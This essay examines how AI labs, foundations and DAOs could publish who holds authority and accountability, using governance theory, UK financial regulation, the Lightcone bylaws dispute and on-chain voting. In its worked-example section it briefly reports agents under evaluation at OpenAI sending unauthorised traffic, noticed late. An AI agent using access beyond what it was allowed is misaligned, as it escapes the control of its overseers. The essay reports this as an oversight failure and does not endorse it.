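# Publishing who holds authority and accountability: AI labs, foundations and on-chain governance compared

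## What would it mean to publish who holds which powers in an organisation?

An organisation that publishes who holds which powers tells outsiders, for each important decision, who can approve it, who can block it, who can reverse it and who must answer for it. At an AI company, for example, the chief executive or a committee might approve the release of a new model. A safety team might have the power to block the release, or only to advise against it. Someone might be able to withdraw the model later if it does harm, and someone might have to explain to a board, a regulator or a court why the company released it.

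AI labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Grant-making foundations give away money from a donor or an endowment, usually under a board of trustees that leaves much of the grant selection to staff. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) runs its rules and treasury at least partly through programs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Its members usually vote with tradable tokens and the ledger records the votes, so a DAO routinely makes public some things that a lab or foundation would have to choose to disclose.

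Authority here means the recognised power to make, block or reverse a given kind of decision. Accountability means the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence. People often have one without the other. For example, a reviewer may be able to veto a decision without ever having to justify the veto, and a press officer may explain decisions they have no power over.

### What counts as accountability

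*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, who compared the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions", meant this definition for public bodies in the European Union. It is narrower than everyday use, in which the word means little more than good conduct.

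Suppose a lab's chief executive has to report on each release to the board, which can ask for the safety test results, conclude that the release was careless, and cut the chief executive's pay. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability. Now suppose the chief executive only writes a blog post about the release. The post may contain more detail than the board ever saw, but the chief executive chose what to include, addressed it to nobody in particular and need not answer questions. On Bovens's definition, this is transparency rather than accountability, although a forum needs transparency to hold anyone to account.

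Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. In 1999 the political scientist Andreas Schedler divided accountability into answerability, the obligation of officials to inform and explain, and enforcement, the capacity to impose sanctions on them. Some writers require only answerability. Bovens also requires the possibility of sanctions, because without it officials are only providing information, not being held to account. But he deliberately writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions", because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress, and because a different body may impose the penalty. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

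Most readers of a lab's records could not punish anyone, but they could pass what they found to a regulator, an investor or a court that can. Where no such body exists, publication has little force. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that AI labs publish a governance map and a decision register, accepts that a record on its own gives answerability without accountability, and that if it can change nothing then "the name is decoration". Even "answerability" seems too strong a word when nobody has the right to question the person named.

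### Authority on paper and in practice

A published rule may be accurate and still give readers the wrong idea of who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions.

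The paper explains this with a small model. A superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Learning takes effort, so neither is always informed. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. If she does not know them and the subordinate does, she approves his proposal, because a project he favours is likely to do her some good and a blind choice could be much worse. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is

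*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is what she gains from her favourite project and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that gain she can expect from his.

Practice can differ greatly from the rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that a board properly examines one release in ten, and the staff know what they are doing nine times in ten. The board then makes its own choice in 10% of cases. In 81% (0.9 × 0.9), the staff's proposal goes through unexamined, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The company's rules would still correctly name the board as the body that decides every release.

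In this model, an uninformed superior approves a better-informed subordinate's proposal because it is sensible to do so, not out of laziness or dishonesty. Aghion and Tirole argue that control shifts towards subordinates when a superior has too many matters to handle, when a decision cannot wait, or when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. They illustrate the time problem with the outside member of a thesis jury, who first looks at the thesis when it arrives and by then can do little except accept it. A board that gets the test results the night before a launch is in much the same position.

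The paper's model also implies that when their aims differ enough, a subordinate may tell a superior less if she has formal authority, for fear that she will use the information to overrule him. When their aims are close, being subordinate can make him more forthcoming. So a lab that moves release approval up to its board could, in a bad case, end up with a board that is told less than before. This is theory, and the paper does not measure how often boards rubber-stamp proposals. It does suggest that outsiders should look beyond the rule itself to how long the board had the documents and whether it has ever changed or refused a proposal.

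### The problem of many hands

Even knowing exactly who did what may not settle who should answer for it. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible. Bovens describes the conduct of large organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The problem of many hands also applies to a model release. One researcher chose the training data, another decided which tests to run, a manager classed an odd result as minor, and an executive had set the launch date months before. Some of them may since have left.

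When it is hard to tell who in an organisation is responsible, the usual response is to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson argued in 1980 that both distort the idea of responsibility. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains that blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. If a search for individuals goes wrong, it punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome, or it lets a leader "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Members can also say that someone else would have done the same thing in their place. This is often true, but if everybody may use that excuse, nobody is responsible.

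Politics also makes it hard to establish who was responsible after a disaster. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks interviewed hundreds of people and produced a 567-page report but declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks the omission made the report less useful to later decision makers.

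Thompson's 2017 chapter proposes naming the people responsible in advance. An organisation should appoint independent, well-informed overseers to monitor how it works and to change, or recommend changing, whatever is likely to fail. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson concedes the irony of addressing a problem of too many people by adding more, though with more precise duties.

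This is the best argument for publishing powers before anything has gone wrong. But it is limited because, as Thompson also grants, a large organisation can do more harm than its members together could fairly answer for. A name in the "who answers" column identifies the person who must explain what happened, without settling how much of the fault is theirs.

### The map, the holders and the decisions

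An organisation that wanted to publish its powers could publish three separate things.

An *authority map* lists decisions and shows who may take, block, override or review each one, and who answers for it. It lists positions, such as "head of safety", and changes only when the rules change. A *list of current holders* shows who holds each position and since when. It changes with every appointment. A *decision record* is a dated entry showing what was decided, by whom, on what evidence and after what objections. These records accumulate as the organisation makes decisions.

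Suppose a reader wants to know whether anyone independent checked a model before a lab released it in May. The map shows her that the head of safety can block a release. The list of holders may show that the post has been vacant since March, or that the head of safety also runs the product division. The decision record for May may show that an evaluator objected in writing and the chief executive went ahead, which she could not have learned from the other two documents. A decision record also helps when an executive pleads ignorance, a common defence. Thompson rejects that plea if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, and there is much less to argue about if the record includes a warning and the date the executive read it.

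Many organisations already publish an organisation chart or a list of directors, but neither does any of these jobs. The chart shows that the head of safety reports to the chief executive, but not whether the head of safety may stop the chief executive from releasing a model. The list of directors comes closest to a list of holders, but it covers only one body and omits what that body may decide, so a reader can't tell whether a model release ever comes before the directors.

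### A worked example

The table below is an authority map for a fictional lab. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Overriding means setting aside a decision or a block.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can block | Who can override | Who is told | Who answers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Head of research | Chief executive | Board | Head of safety, before the run | Head of research, to the chief executive |
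| Release a model | Chief executive | Head of safety | Board | Board, before the release | Chief executive, to the board |
| Halt a running agent | The team that launched it | Nobody | Not stated | Head of safety, after the halt | Not stated |
| Dismiss the head of safety | Chief executive | Nobody | Nobody | Board, within 30 days | Chief executive, to the board |

The gap is in the row for halting an agent, because only the team that launched the agent can stop it. If that team is asleep, has moved on to other work, or mistakenly believes nothing is wrong, the map lists no one else who could step in, and nobody has to explain a failure to act. The "nobody" in that row means that no one can block a halt, which is probably wise and appears to be a deliberate choice by the lab. The two cells marked "not stated" are questions the lab never settled.

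Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a slow reaction of this kind. In their account, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents under evaluation in May 2026, but its wider significance became clear only with an audit in July. No table would make people understand such a signal sooner, but a completed row does settle who is responsible for finding out what it means.

Two of the rows conflict, though each looks reasonable alone. Only the board, not the chief executive, can overrule the head of safety's block on a release. But the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, nobody can prevent it, and the board may not hear of it for thirty days. In the meantime, a more compliant successor could clear the model. The board would learn of the release beforehand, as the rules require, but perhaps not that the previous head of safety had objected. The lab could fix this by changing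 one cell so that dismissing the head of safety needs the board's consent.

The conflict matters even if the dismissal never happens, because a head of safety who knows the rules may choose not to use the veto. The lab's decision records would then contain only unopposed releases, just as they would if no release had deserved opposition. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the head of safety would have formal authority to block releases but very little real authority. An outsider with the map and the records would have reason to suspect this but could not prove it.

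### Holacracy, an existing form of the idea

Some organisations already write down their powers in this sort of detail. Holacracy is a management system that distributes authority among written roles. Under version 5.0 of HolacracyOne's *Holacracy Constitution*, the rulebook that an organisation adopts, a role has a name and at least one of a purpose, "domains" that only the role may control, and "accountabilities", the ongoing activities it carries out. The role exists apart from whoever fills it. Roles sit inside "circles", and a circle's lead can give a role to anyone willing and take it away at any time. The lead automatically holds any empty role, which would have helped the fictional lab with its vacancies. Unwritten rules have no force over the organisation's members, whom the constitution calls partners: "No implicit expectations or constraints have any power over a Partner".

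HolacracyOne publishes its own roles. According to the page for its *General Company* circle, the Financial Steward controls distributions to members and partners, and the Holacracy Spokesperson controls who gets the role of Book Writer. The page lists the Book Writer's purpose as "Unspecified". An outsider can learn more about who may do what from this page than from most organisation charts.

It is still only part of what an authority map would need. In Holacracy, an "accountability" is a task, such as managing the investment portfolio, rather than a duty to answer to a forum. Partners must share their projects and priorities with colleagues who ask, and give a reason when they refuse a request to affect something they control, but they owe these duties only to other insiders. The people who adopted the constitution, whom HolacracyOne calls the ratifiers, may amend or repeal it by whatever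 authority they used to adopt it. The list of roles therefore leaves out the organisation's largest power, which belongs to whoever can rewrite the list. The fictional lab's table has the same gap, since none of its four rows covers the decision to change the table.

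## How does a public record of authority help people find problems?

People find problems in a public record by comparing one part with another, or with events they can see for themselves. For example, a reader can check an organisation's rules against its list of office-holders or its past decisions. The table shows six faults that a reader could find this way, with examples from an invented grant-making foundation.

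| Fault | What the reader compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An act beyond someone's powers | Authority map and decision record | A programme officer approves a $2 million grant when her limit is $500,000 |
| A duty nobody performed | Authority map and decision record | The trustees must review conflicts of interest every January, and there is no entry for two years |
| A vacant post | Authority map and list of holders | Large grants need the ethics adviser's consent, and nobody has held the post since spring |
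| One person on both sides of a check | Authority map and list of holders | The treasurer who requests payments is also the second signatory |
| A power that the people it restrains can cancel | Rows of the authority map | An ombudsman investigates the trustees, who can dismiss the ombudsman |
| Leaders who are wrong about the rules | Governing documents and what leaders say | The chair believes the trustees can remove the founder, and the bylaws give them no such power |

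The weak ombudsman is the easiest of these problems to find, because anyone can spot it from the rules alone, before the ombudsman has investigated anything. A neglected duty is harder to find, because a missing entry may mean that the trustees skipped the review or that they held it without recording it. A programme officer who knowingly exceeds her limit has a strong reason to keep the grant out of the record, so readers will catch her only if they can see the grant elsewhere, for example in the recipient's accounts.

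The rules that cancel a power may also be in a different document from the one that grants it. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, gives an example in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). Under OpenAI's framework for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group advised on whether a model was safe enough to deploy, but the chief executive could override it. Saunders adds that the company could have dismissed a dissenting member and then used a non-disparagement agreement to stop them from discussing the dispute with the public or the government. OpenAI took steps to undo these agreements after they became public. Someone who read only the framework would have known that the group could be overruled, but not that its members risked being silenced. In a related case, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the powers of the trust that elects some of the company's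 directors.

### Inspections and alarms

Someone still has to compare the public record with what happens in practice. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of agency actions for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

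McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms to patrols, in reply to critics who said it neglected oversight because it did little patrolling. Patrols spend time on agencies that have done nothing wrong and, because they cover only a sample, miss violations that have hurt somebody. With alarms, people who have been hurt tend to come forward on their own and do much of the work of finding the evidence.

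A public record of who holds authority makes it easier for people to report problems. An applicant who suspects that a foundation turned her down improperly can look up who was entitled to decide and where to send her complaint. But relying on complaints works best when people know they have been wronged. If a lab releases a model after a careless safety review, the people at risk may not know until something goes wrong, and for the worst harms a complaint afterwards is of little use. That is a good reason to keep some routine inspection, however good the public record is.

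Complaints may also be mistaken or self-interested, and whoever receives them may know less than the people they are about. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who assumed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounted to giving it away, and others who assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this. At an AI lab, the usefulness of a complaint would depend largely on whether the board or regulator that received it could check it.

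### How many readers does it take?

A simple model shows how much difference the number of readers can make. Suppose a record contains a fault and *n* people read it independently. Each has a probability *p* of noticing the fault and reporting it. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, 20 readers have an 18% chance of catching the fault and 200 readers have an 87% chance. It takes 69 readers to reach an even chance and about 300 to reach 95%. Ten auditors who each had a 15% chance would together catch the fault 80% of the time, so a crowd of inattentive readers can do better than a few careful ones.

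The model also shows what to conclude when nobody complains. Suppose that one record in five contains a fault, and that readers never report a fault that isn't there. If 200 people have read a record and said nothing, the chance that it contains a fault falls from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.134) ÷ (0.2 × 0.134 + 0.8) ≈ 3%

where 0.134 is the chance that all 200 would miss it. After 20 silent readers, the chance is still 17%. Silence from a small readership is therefore almost no evidence that all is well.

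These figures depend on the readers being independent, and real readers often share blind spots. Suppose that no reader can recognise half of the possible faults, perhaps because the readers are all engineers and those faults are in company law. Each reader has a 2% chance of catching any given fault in the other half, so the average is still 1%. Together, 200 readers would catch a fault only 49% of the time, and if they report nothing, there is still an 11% chance that one exists. Adding another thousand engineers would barely help, because detection can never rise above 50%, but adding one lawyer might help more.

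The other weak point is *n*, because people who have access to a document on a website may not read it. If one visitor in ten reads the bylaws, 200 visitors include only 20 readers. Each visitor may also leave the reading to others, since it is dull and everyone benefits if somebody else does it.

False alarms make a complaint weaker evidence of a real fault. If each of 200 readers has a one in a thousand chance of reporting a fault that does not exist, a sound record will still attract at least one complaint 18% of the time. If one record in five has a fault, a record that has drawn a complaint has only about a 55% chance of containing a real one. Somebody has to check the complaints, and the organisation has to answer those that turn out to be wrong.

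Publication could also deter people, even if few read the record. A treasurer who thinks someone might notice may decline to act as second signatory. The model leaves out this effect, which is difficult to measure because faults that never occur can't be observed.

### The Lightcone bylaws

LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, run by a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure. In a thread about moderation, Lightcone's founder, Oliver Habryka, called LessWrong "(approximately) my forum". Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor, wondered how that could be true of a nonprofit, which a board would normally oversee. Dai looked up Lightcone's bylaws, filed with the State of California. They described an organisation with a single member, Habryka, who chose a board of one to three directors.

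Habryka replied that Lightcone had a board of three, and that he had appointed the other two directors but did not have sole control. Dai then pointed to a clause giving the member "the exclusive right to remove a director, with or without cause". Since the bylaws allowed a board of one, Habryka could apparently remove both of the others at any time and continue as the only director.

Habryka said Dai was misreading the bylaws. He quoted a passage under which the directors themselves were the members, which would have given all three a vote on who stayed. Dai had missed this passage, as had a couple of AI models Dai had consulted. Dai apologised and corrected the original post.

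Dai checked again, this time with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and learned that Habryka had mistaken an emergency provision for the ordinary rule. Habryka had quoted only the second half of a sentence. The first half, at the bottom of the previous page, limited the rule to cases in which the members had died, resigned or become incapacitated without naming a successor.

Habryka accepted that Dai might be right and said that, if so, he had not known. He had recruited the two directors on the understanding that they could dismiss him and he could not dismiss them. On Dai's reading, they could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then remove them as directors and rehire himself. Habryka said that if the directors could not fire him, he should fix that. He thought his clear statements to them might already have given them the power, but that Lightcone might not have followed the correct formalities.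 He promised to look into it within a week or two. Dai's post now carries a note that Habryka still has the power to remove the directors and that this was unintentional. An amended filing would show whether he has since given it up.

Anyone could read the bylaws, but nobody read them closely until an argument about moderation. Even the two directors, who had the most reason to know whether they could be removed, had apparently not noticed the problem. The first correction was also wrong. Dai was right, then deferred to the person who seemed most likely to know, and by then several readers had missed the same clause. AI models were an easy way to get more readings, but the ones Dai asked first all missed the same thing. Asking the same model fifty times would not give fifty independent readings.

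Even a correct reading of Lightcone's bylaws would have given an incomplete picture of who controls LessWrong. Another nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, owns the forum's web address and holds the licence to its content, so in a serious dispute it could conceivably find another team to run the site. A list of Lightcone's directors would not show this check on Habryka, because it comes from a property right.

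Readers can also understand an organization's rules but be mistaken about who holds office. A blogger's post, *Some concerns about Ladybird's bylaws* (2026), examined the Ladybird Browser Initiative, a nonprofit that is building a web browser. Its bylaws create "Designators", who serve for life, choose the directors and can remove them without giving a reason. The board cannot amend the bylaws without the Designators' written consent. The June 2026 post named two Designators, Christopher Wanstrath and Andreas Kling. But the Ladybird Browser Initiative's *Board resolution accepting Chris Wanstrath's resignation* (2025) shows that Wanstrath had given up the role in July 2025, leaving Kling as the only Designator. The blogger was right that power was concentrated but understated how much, because the bylaws named the original Designators and the resignation was recorded in a separate document.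 A dated list of current Designators, linked from the bylaws, would have prevented the mistake.

### Responsibility maps in UK finance

Anecdotes like these cannot show how often a written record of authority helps. The closest thing to a large test comes from British finance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

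Under the regime, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they must answer for. Banks and insurers also draw up a management responsibilities map, which describes the firm's management and governance arrangements in one place. The regulators approve senior managers before they start. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they are responsible for. The regime comes close to combining an authority map with a forum, a body that managers must answer to.

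Most of it is not public, however. Anyone can use the Financial Services Register to look up who holds an approved senior role at a firm. Firms send the statements and maps to the regulators but need not publish them. In the previous section's terms, the public gets a list of holders, while the regulators get something like the authority map. Outsiders see how an individual decision was made mainly when a regulator publishes the findings of an enforcement case. The regime therefore provides some evidence about whether writing responsibilities down helps inspectors, but very little about whether the public would find faults if it could read the maps.

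The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on regulatory data, interviews, and surveys of the PRA's own supervisors and of a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers. Among those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors were increasingly writing to firms after meetings to ask which senior manager would be responsible for fixing a given risk. Some firms said the regime had prompted better handovers between senior staff.

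These results are encouraging but weak. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms that the PRA regulates. A bigger problem is that firms had an obvious reason to give their own regulator a favourable answer, and the PRA itself urged caution on this point. There was also no comparison group of similar firms outside the regime. A separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is somewhat more persuasive. The share who believed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, although the survey covered a wider set of staff by then and other things changed in those years.

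The figures on discipline and pay are less impressive. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline somebody for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, or about one for every 490 of the roughly 7,850 senior management posts. The PRA called the total "modest" and said it was hard to know what the right level would be. Few notifications could mean that managers behaved well, or that firms preferred not to report breaches. Firms cut individuals' bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but older pay rules already required this practice, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added to it.

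Enforcement has been sparse too. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the cases it had finished by 2020 mostly concerned breaches of the standards that preceded the regime. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA had opened 34 investigations by September 2020, of which 11 had closed without action and one had led to a fine. The consultancy that obtained the figures said the regime's effectiveness "remains under question". Cases take years, though, and most of the nearly 50,000 firms covered had joined only in December 2019. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers by April 2022.

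### The TSB case

The fine that Macfarlanes was writing about shows how people can use a statement of responsibilities after a failure. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. Customers immediately had trouble with online, telephone and mobile banking. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some of the problems lasted for months.

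TSB had outsourced the new platform to SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, Sabadell, and SABIS relied on other suppliers. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), the statement of responsibilities of TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for compliance with the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the relationship with SABIS was his responsibility. With dozens of teams and several companies involved, it could easily have been unclear who was accountable, but the PRA could start with a document that recorded whose job it had been to make sure that SABIS was ready.

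The PRA then had to establish what Abarca did. On 5 April 2018, just over two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Parts of the letter stated intentions or expectations, some tests were unfinished, and the assurances from other suppliers came with caveats. Abarca told the board that SABIS was ready and that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation. His statement covered the letter in one paragraph, and the board's papers did not include the letter itself. The PRA found that he had relied on it too heavily, without investigating or challenging it enough, and that TSB had not properly reassessed SABIS after problems with earlier, smaller launches. It fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million, after a similar discount.

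The statement of responsibilities established who was accountable, but it did not stop the migration or alert anyone beforehand. Customers discovered the failure, and the fine came almost five years later. A better decision record might have helped in April 2018. If the board had received the letter, a director could have seen that "ready" partly meant "expected to be ready" and asked about the outstanding tests.

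A list of who held authority might also have led people to ask about Abarca's ties to SABIS. Before he joined TSB, he had run SABIS's Spanish company, so he was overseeing a supplier he had recently helped to lead. The PRA did not base its penalty on this, and familiarity with a supplier can be useful, but an outsider would want the board to have considered the connection.

Macfarlanes notes that the case was decided on Abarca's own conduct and left open whether a senior manager could be liable for failings by their staff. A responsibilities map can make that question easier to raise, but it doesn't determine whether the manager is liable.

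### Cutting the paperwork

Britain has since decided that the regime costs too much. The regulators and the Treasury consulted on changes in July 2025, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) found a widespread wish to streamline the rules without losing their benefits. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. Chambers' *Financial Services Spotlight* (2026) explains that firms now have up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, which means the regulators' copies can be out of date. A firm could move responsibility for a risky supplier to a new manager in January and report it in July. Even if the firm kept its own copy up to date, an inspector using the regulator's copy in the meantime could go to the wrong person.

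The government also intends to remove the requirement for statements of responsibilities from legislation so that the regulators can cover it in their own, more flexible rules, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026). This would not abolish the statements, but it would make them easier to change.

In October 2026, the regulators proposed a second round of reforms. Firms themselves must now formally certify significant risk-takers below the top level each year, and the proposals would end this requirement for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior posts, firms would notify the FCA of an appointment instead of seeking its approval. Lawyers quoted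 in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear this could let unsuitable people in. The savings come mostly from fewer checks on individuals, and a lab that published an authority map would not need to vet 139,000 people. Still, the history suggests that keeping such records current is a real expense, and that organisations will press to update them less often.

### Publishing findings instead of powers

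Some people question whether powers are the right thing to publish. Saunders's first principle for companies racing to build highly capable AI was to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for their decisions as circumstances allow. One commenter on Saunders's post would have put more weight on transparency and informing the relevant groups than on authority and accountability. The commenter thought the public should know how capable the models are, how whistleblowing works, what the process is for deciding whether a model is safe, how that process works in practice, and what the result was. If people knew all this, the commenter argued, "natural mechanisms" would avert the worst problems.

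A public record of who holds authority may not reveal problems that test results would. The public could have known every detail of Abarca's responsibilities in April 2018 without knowing that tests were unfinished. Someone deciding whether to worry about a new AI model would likewise learn more from the safety results than from the name of the person who approved them. Saunders seems to partly agree. In SB 1047, a bill then before California's legislature, he most valued the requirement that companies disclose their risk assessments and safety measures, and the protection for whistleblowers.

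But much of what the commenter wants published is information about authority. Explaining how a safety process works in practice requires explaining who can overrule it. A lab could publish excellent test results and an accurate account of its advisory group's recommendation, and readers would still misjudge the lab if they did not know that the chief executive could disregard both. The record should also name whoever decides which results the public sees.

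The Lightcone case raises a different problem for the commenter's view. If Habryka had published a description of how his board worked, he would have written, in good faith, that the directors could fire him. Readers would have learned more about the process but been wrong about the most important part of it, and only the bylaws exposed the error. The commenter also does not explain what the "natural mechanisms" are. Presumably they include customers leaving, employees objecting and governments stepping in. All of these require someone who can act on the information, and employees and governments will act faster if they know whose decision to challenge.

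Another commenter objected to broad accountability on different grounds, quoting an older essay in which Habryka argued that organisations make a mistake when they try to answer to a vague idea of "the public". In his account, someone misunderstands a statement, the organisation says less, more misunderstandings follow, and eventually a press department handles everything. Habryka preferred to have a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a nonprofit board, examine the organisation closely in a way that a wider audience can see.

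This is a sensible way to combine inspection with alarms, because a few people see the sensitive material and everyone else can check whether those few are independent. But it works only if the organisation cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes what they find. On Dai's reading of the bylaws, Habryka's own board did not meet this condition, and Habryka was unaware of it. So an organisation that shows its safety evidence only to a small group still has a reason to publish who appoints the group, who can dismiss its members, and what they are entitled to see.

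## How does on-chain governance record who decided what?

In on-chain governance, a program on a public blockchain counts an organisation's votes and often carries out the result. The program can control the organisation's money, so a successful vote can release a payment without anyone going to a bank. People take part through addresses, which work like account numbers, and each address has a secret key. To vote, someone signs an instruction with her key, and the network adds it to the blockchain, a ledger that grows in numbered batches called blocks. On Ethereum, the blockchain that many DAOs use, a new block arrives about every 12 seconds, so block numbers can serve as dates.

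The tokens that members vote with are called governance tokens, and each typically carries one vote.

### The life of a proposal

Suppose a DAO has issued 100 million tokens, and a member wants the DAO to pay a team 500,000 tokens for a security audit. The DAO votes using the Governor, a standard program from OpenZeppelin, which publishes ready-made blockchain code. The voting times and quorum in this example come from OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, and the other figures are fictional.

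Tokens don't count as votes until their holder delegates them to an address, which can be her own or anyone else's. She keeps the tokens and can switch delegates at any time. *Voting with delegation*, an Ethereum technical standard for governance tokens, requires the token's program to publish each switch, with the addresses of the holder, the old delegate and the new one, and the resulting change in each delegate's voting power. Anyone can therefore trace a delegate's votes back to the addresses that delegated them, and see which addresses have since withdrawn theirs.

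To propose the grant, an address must have at least 250,000 votes. The proposal includes a description in ordinary language and the exact instructions that the program will run if the vote succeeds, which transfer 500,000 tokens to the team's address. The public entry contains both, along with the proposer's address and the start and end of voting. The program calculates the proposal's identification number from the instructions and the description, so nobody can edit either one unnoticed after voting starts.

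One day later, the program fixes everyone's voting power as of a specific block, and voting opens for a week. This prevents a holder from voting, sending her tokens to a second address and voting again. The delay gives people time to buy tokens or change their delegate. Anyone can still look up how many votes an address had at that block years later.

Three delegates vote on the audit:

| Delegate | Own tokens | Lent by others | Voting power | Vote |
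|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,600,000 | For |
| B | 1,700,000 | 0 | 1,700,000 | Against |
| C | 300,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 | Abstain |

Each vote has its own public entry. OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the program's reference manual, gives the format. The entry for delegate C might look like this, with the long numbers shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Voter | 0x4f…a2 |
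| Proposal | 7714…093 |
| Choice | 2 (abstain) |
| Weight | 1,500,000 |
| Reason | "I used to work with this team." |

The reason is optional, and a delegate can leave it blank.

The program then checks the quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part. The quorum is 4% of the supply, or 4 million votes, and in this version of the Governor only votes in favour and abstentions count towards it. Together they total 4.1 million, so the quorum is met. More votes are in favour than against, so the grant passes with the support of 2.6% of all tokens.

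Delegate C's abstention decided the result. If C had not voted at all, only 2.6 million votes would have counted towards the quorum, and the grant would have failed. C may have meant to stay out of the decision because of a conflict of interest, but the abstention got a former colleague's grant approved. Anyone who knows the counting rule can work out the abstention's effect from the public entries.

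Before the money moves, someone queues the grant in a timelock, a program that holds back approved actions for a set period, here two days. This creates a public entry showing the earliest time the payment can go out. OpenZeppelin recommends a timelock so that users who dislike a decision can leave before it takes effect. The delay also gives people time to check that the instructions match the description. Faridi (2026) reports in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* that the exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect. But Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that a delay doesn't stop a harmful action unless somebody notices it and has the power to cancel it.

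After two days, anyone can trigger the payment if the DAO has left that role open. The timelock sends the tokens, and the ledger records the transfer and the proposal's execution. The process has taken ten days.

### Rules that the program enforces

A company's staff can break its bylaws without anyone noticing. The foundation officer in the earlier example could exceed her grant limit because nothing connected the limit to the bank account. With the Governor, an address with too few votes cannot create a proposal, no delegate can vote twice on a proposal, and nobody can execute a proposal that has failed or is still waiting in the timelock. Any such attempt produces an error and moves no money. The program can also protect its own settings, such as the length of the voting period, so that only a successful proposal can change them.

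When someone uses a power in on-chain governance, the ledger records it automatically, so nobody has to remember to write it up. If the ledger shows no on-chain vote on a proposal, no such vote took place.

A program can block forbidden actions, but it can't make people carry out their duties. If the DAO's members have agreed to review conflicts of interest every January, the Governor will keep running normally even if nobody does the review.

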